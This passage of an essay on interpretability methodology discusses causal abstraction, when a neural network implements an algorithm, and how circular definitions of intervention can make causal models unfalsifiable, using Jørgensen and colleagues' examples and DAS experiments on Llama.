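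The theorem is narrower than Putnam's claim because it covers only algorithms that solve the same task as the network. It doesn't imply, for example, that a network for adding numbers also runs a word processor. But algorithms that solve the same task are the ones interpretability researchers want to choose between.

### Generalisation as a test of implementation

Geiger, Harding and Icard base their account of implementation on causal abstraction. They argue that what a system computes depends on how the causal relations among its parts match those in the computation, under a suitable translation. They propose studying which translations are suitable through generalisation and prediction.

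This does deal with Putnam's rock. To know which of tomorrow's physical states will count as "state 1", we must first work out what the automaton will be doing then, so the mapping can't be used to predict anything. The lookup table in the proof by Sutter and colleagues has the same weakness.

Learned maps are harder to exclude. If generalisation means success on new examples of the same kind, some false explanations, such as the sentiment feature in Llama, also generalise.

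An explanation that predicts every new swap may still not be as good as a true one, because its predictions may depend more on the map than on the network. This probably happened when a flexible map scored well on a network with random weights.

The appeal to prediction is much stronger if it covers changes unlike the swaps used in training. Sutter and colleagues ran such a test by removing the plane that their map had linked to the carry, and Llama still added almost as well as before. Another test is to prune or retrain part of a network and check whether the explanation predicts which abilities suffer. An explanation that works only through its map would give no reason to expect any particular result.

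Even this won't always produce a single answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss an equality circuit that has two correct descriptions, and no prediction can distinguish between them. A researcher can still say that the circuit compares the two pairs at its last step, as long as they also say which variables they are using.

### When the result decides what counts as an intervention

An alignment map also determines which changes to the activations count as setting one of the algorithm's variables. If researchers can decide this after seeing the result, they can protect any algorithm from refutation. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, explain the problem for causal models in general with a conversation between Omar and Sofia.

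Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, and wants to know which causes the other. Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells him to set B to 5 and predicts that A will keep its usual distribution. Omar finds a way to set B to 5, but now A is always 1. Sofia says that he must have changed A as well, so this wasn't the intervention she meant. He tries another way, and this time A keeps its usual distribution. Sofia takes this as proof that she was right.

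Someone who believed that B causes A could argue the same way. Given Omar's data, that model predicts a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5 for A when B is 5. They would reject Omar's last attempt and wait for one that produced these numbers.

To state this formally, let P_a be the distribution that an action a produces in the world, and let P_{M;d} be the one that a model M predicts for an intervention d. Sofia's rule is

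$$a \text{ counts as } d \iff P_a = P_{M;d}.$$

A model is valid if it correctly predicts the result of every action that counts as one of its interventions. Under Sofia's rule, this condition is true by definition, so every model that fits the ordinary observations is valid and no experiment can refute it.

It's tempting to think that careful researchers would never use such a rule. But Jørgensen and colleagues prove that four reasonable-sounding requirements lead to it, at least for actions that change the distribution:

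- An action that produces exactly what the model predicts for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- An action can't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions one is considering.
- An action doesn't count as an intervention if it creates dependencies that the model's causal graph excludes.

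To see why, suppose that an action a counts as the intervention d. The result of a must respect the causal graph, so the model has some intervention d′ that predicts exactly this result, though d′ may have to change the rule for every variable. Considering d′ doesn't change whether a counts as d. Since a produces what d′ predicts, it also counts as d′. But a can't count as two interventions with different predictions, so d must also predict the result that a produced, which is again Sofia's rule.

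They avoid the problem by giving up at least one requirement and stating explicitly which actions count as which interventions. For example, one can insist that an intervention set a variable independently of its usual causes, or that it change only one variable. If an action meets the chosen conditions and the prediction fails, the model is wrong, and nobody can save it by proposing a more complicated intervention.

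They illustrate this with total cholesterol, which in their simplified model is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol. Heart disease goes up by 2 for each unit of LDL and down by 1 for each unit of HDL. In ordinary data where the two vary equally and independently, it goes up by 0.5 on average for each unit of total cholesterol. Suppose a treatment raises LDL by one unit. A model that contains only total cholesterol predicts a rise of 0.5, but the actual rise is 2. This error makes the model false under the stricter rules, which count the treatment as an intervention on total cholesterol, but not under Sofia's rule, which doesn't count it as one.

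The more actions strict rules admit, the more likely they are to rule out a useful model. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore also consider counting only the simplest action that brings about a change. Whether the model is true then depends on what "simplest" means. In one example, a person can go to any of three positions on the left. The nearest has a reward of −1, and the other two have a reward of +1. If the simplest way to go left is to pick a position at random, the model correctly predicts a two-thirds chance of +1. If it is to take the fewest steps, the person always gets −1 and the model is false. The measure of simplicity has to come from outside the model to avoid bringing back the circularity.

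Causal abstraction defines interventions on the algorithm through interventions on a more detailed system. But interventions on that system also need a definition, which could require a still more detailed system, and so on. Jørgensen and colleagues consider artificial neural networks an exception, because a network is built as a causal model and it is clear what setting a neuron to a value means. It is much less clear what counts as an intervention that makes a language model more honest, since developers could attempt this with several training methods that also change other things.

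The exception covers the neurons but not the variables of the algorithm. DAS searches for a change to the activations that produces the output predicted for "set Y1 to True", then treats that change as setting Y1 to True. During training, this is very close to what Sofia does. The circularity ends once the researcher freezes the map and tests it on new swaps, because the map then determines what counts as setting Y1 before anyone sees the output. The explanation can now fail, although passing doesn't make it true, as the false carry variables in Llama showed. Discarding failed swaps afterwards would make the test circular again, unless the researcher had specified in advance which inputs the explanation covers.
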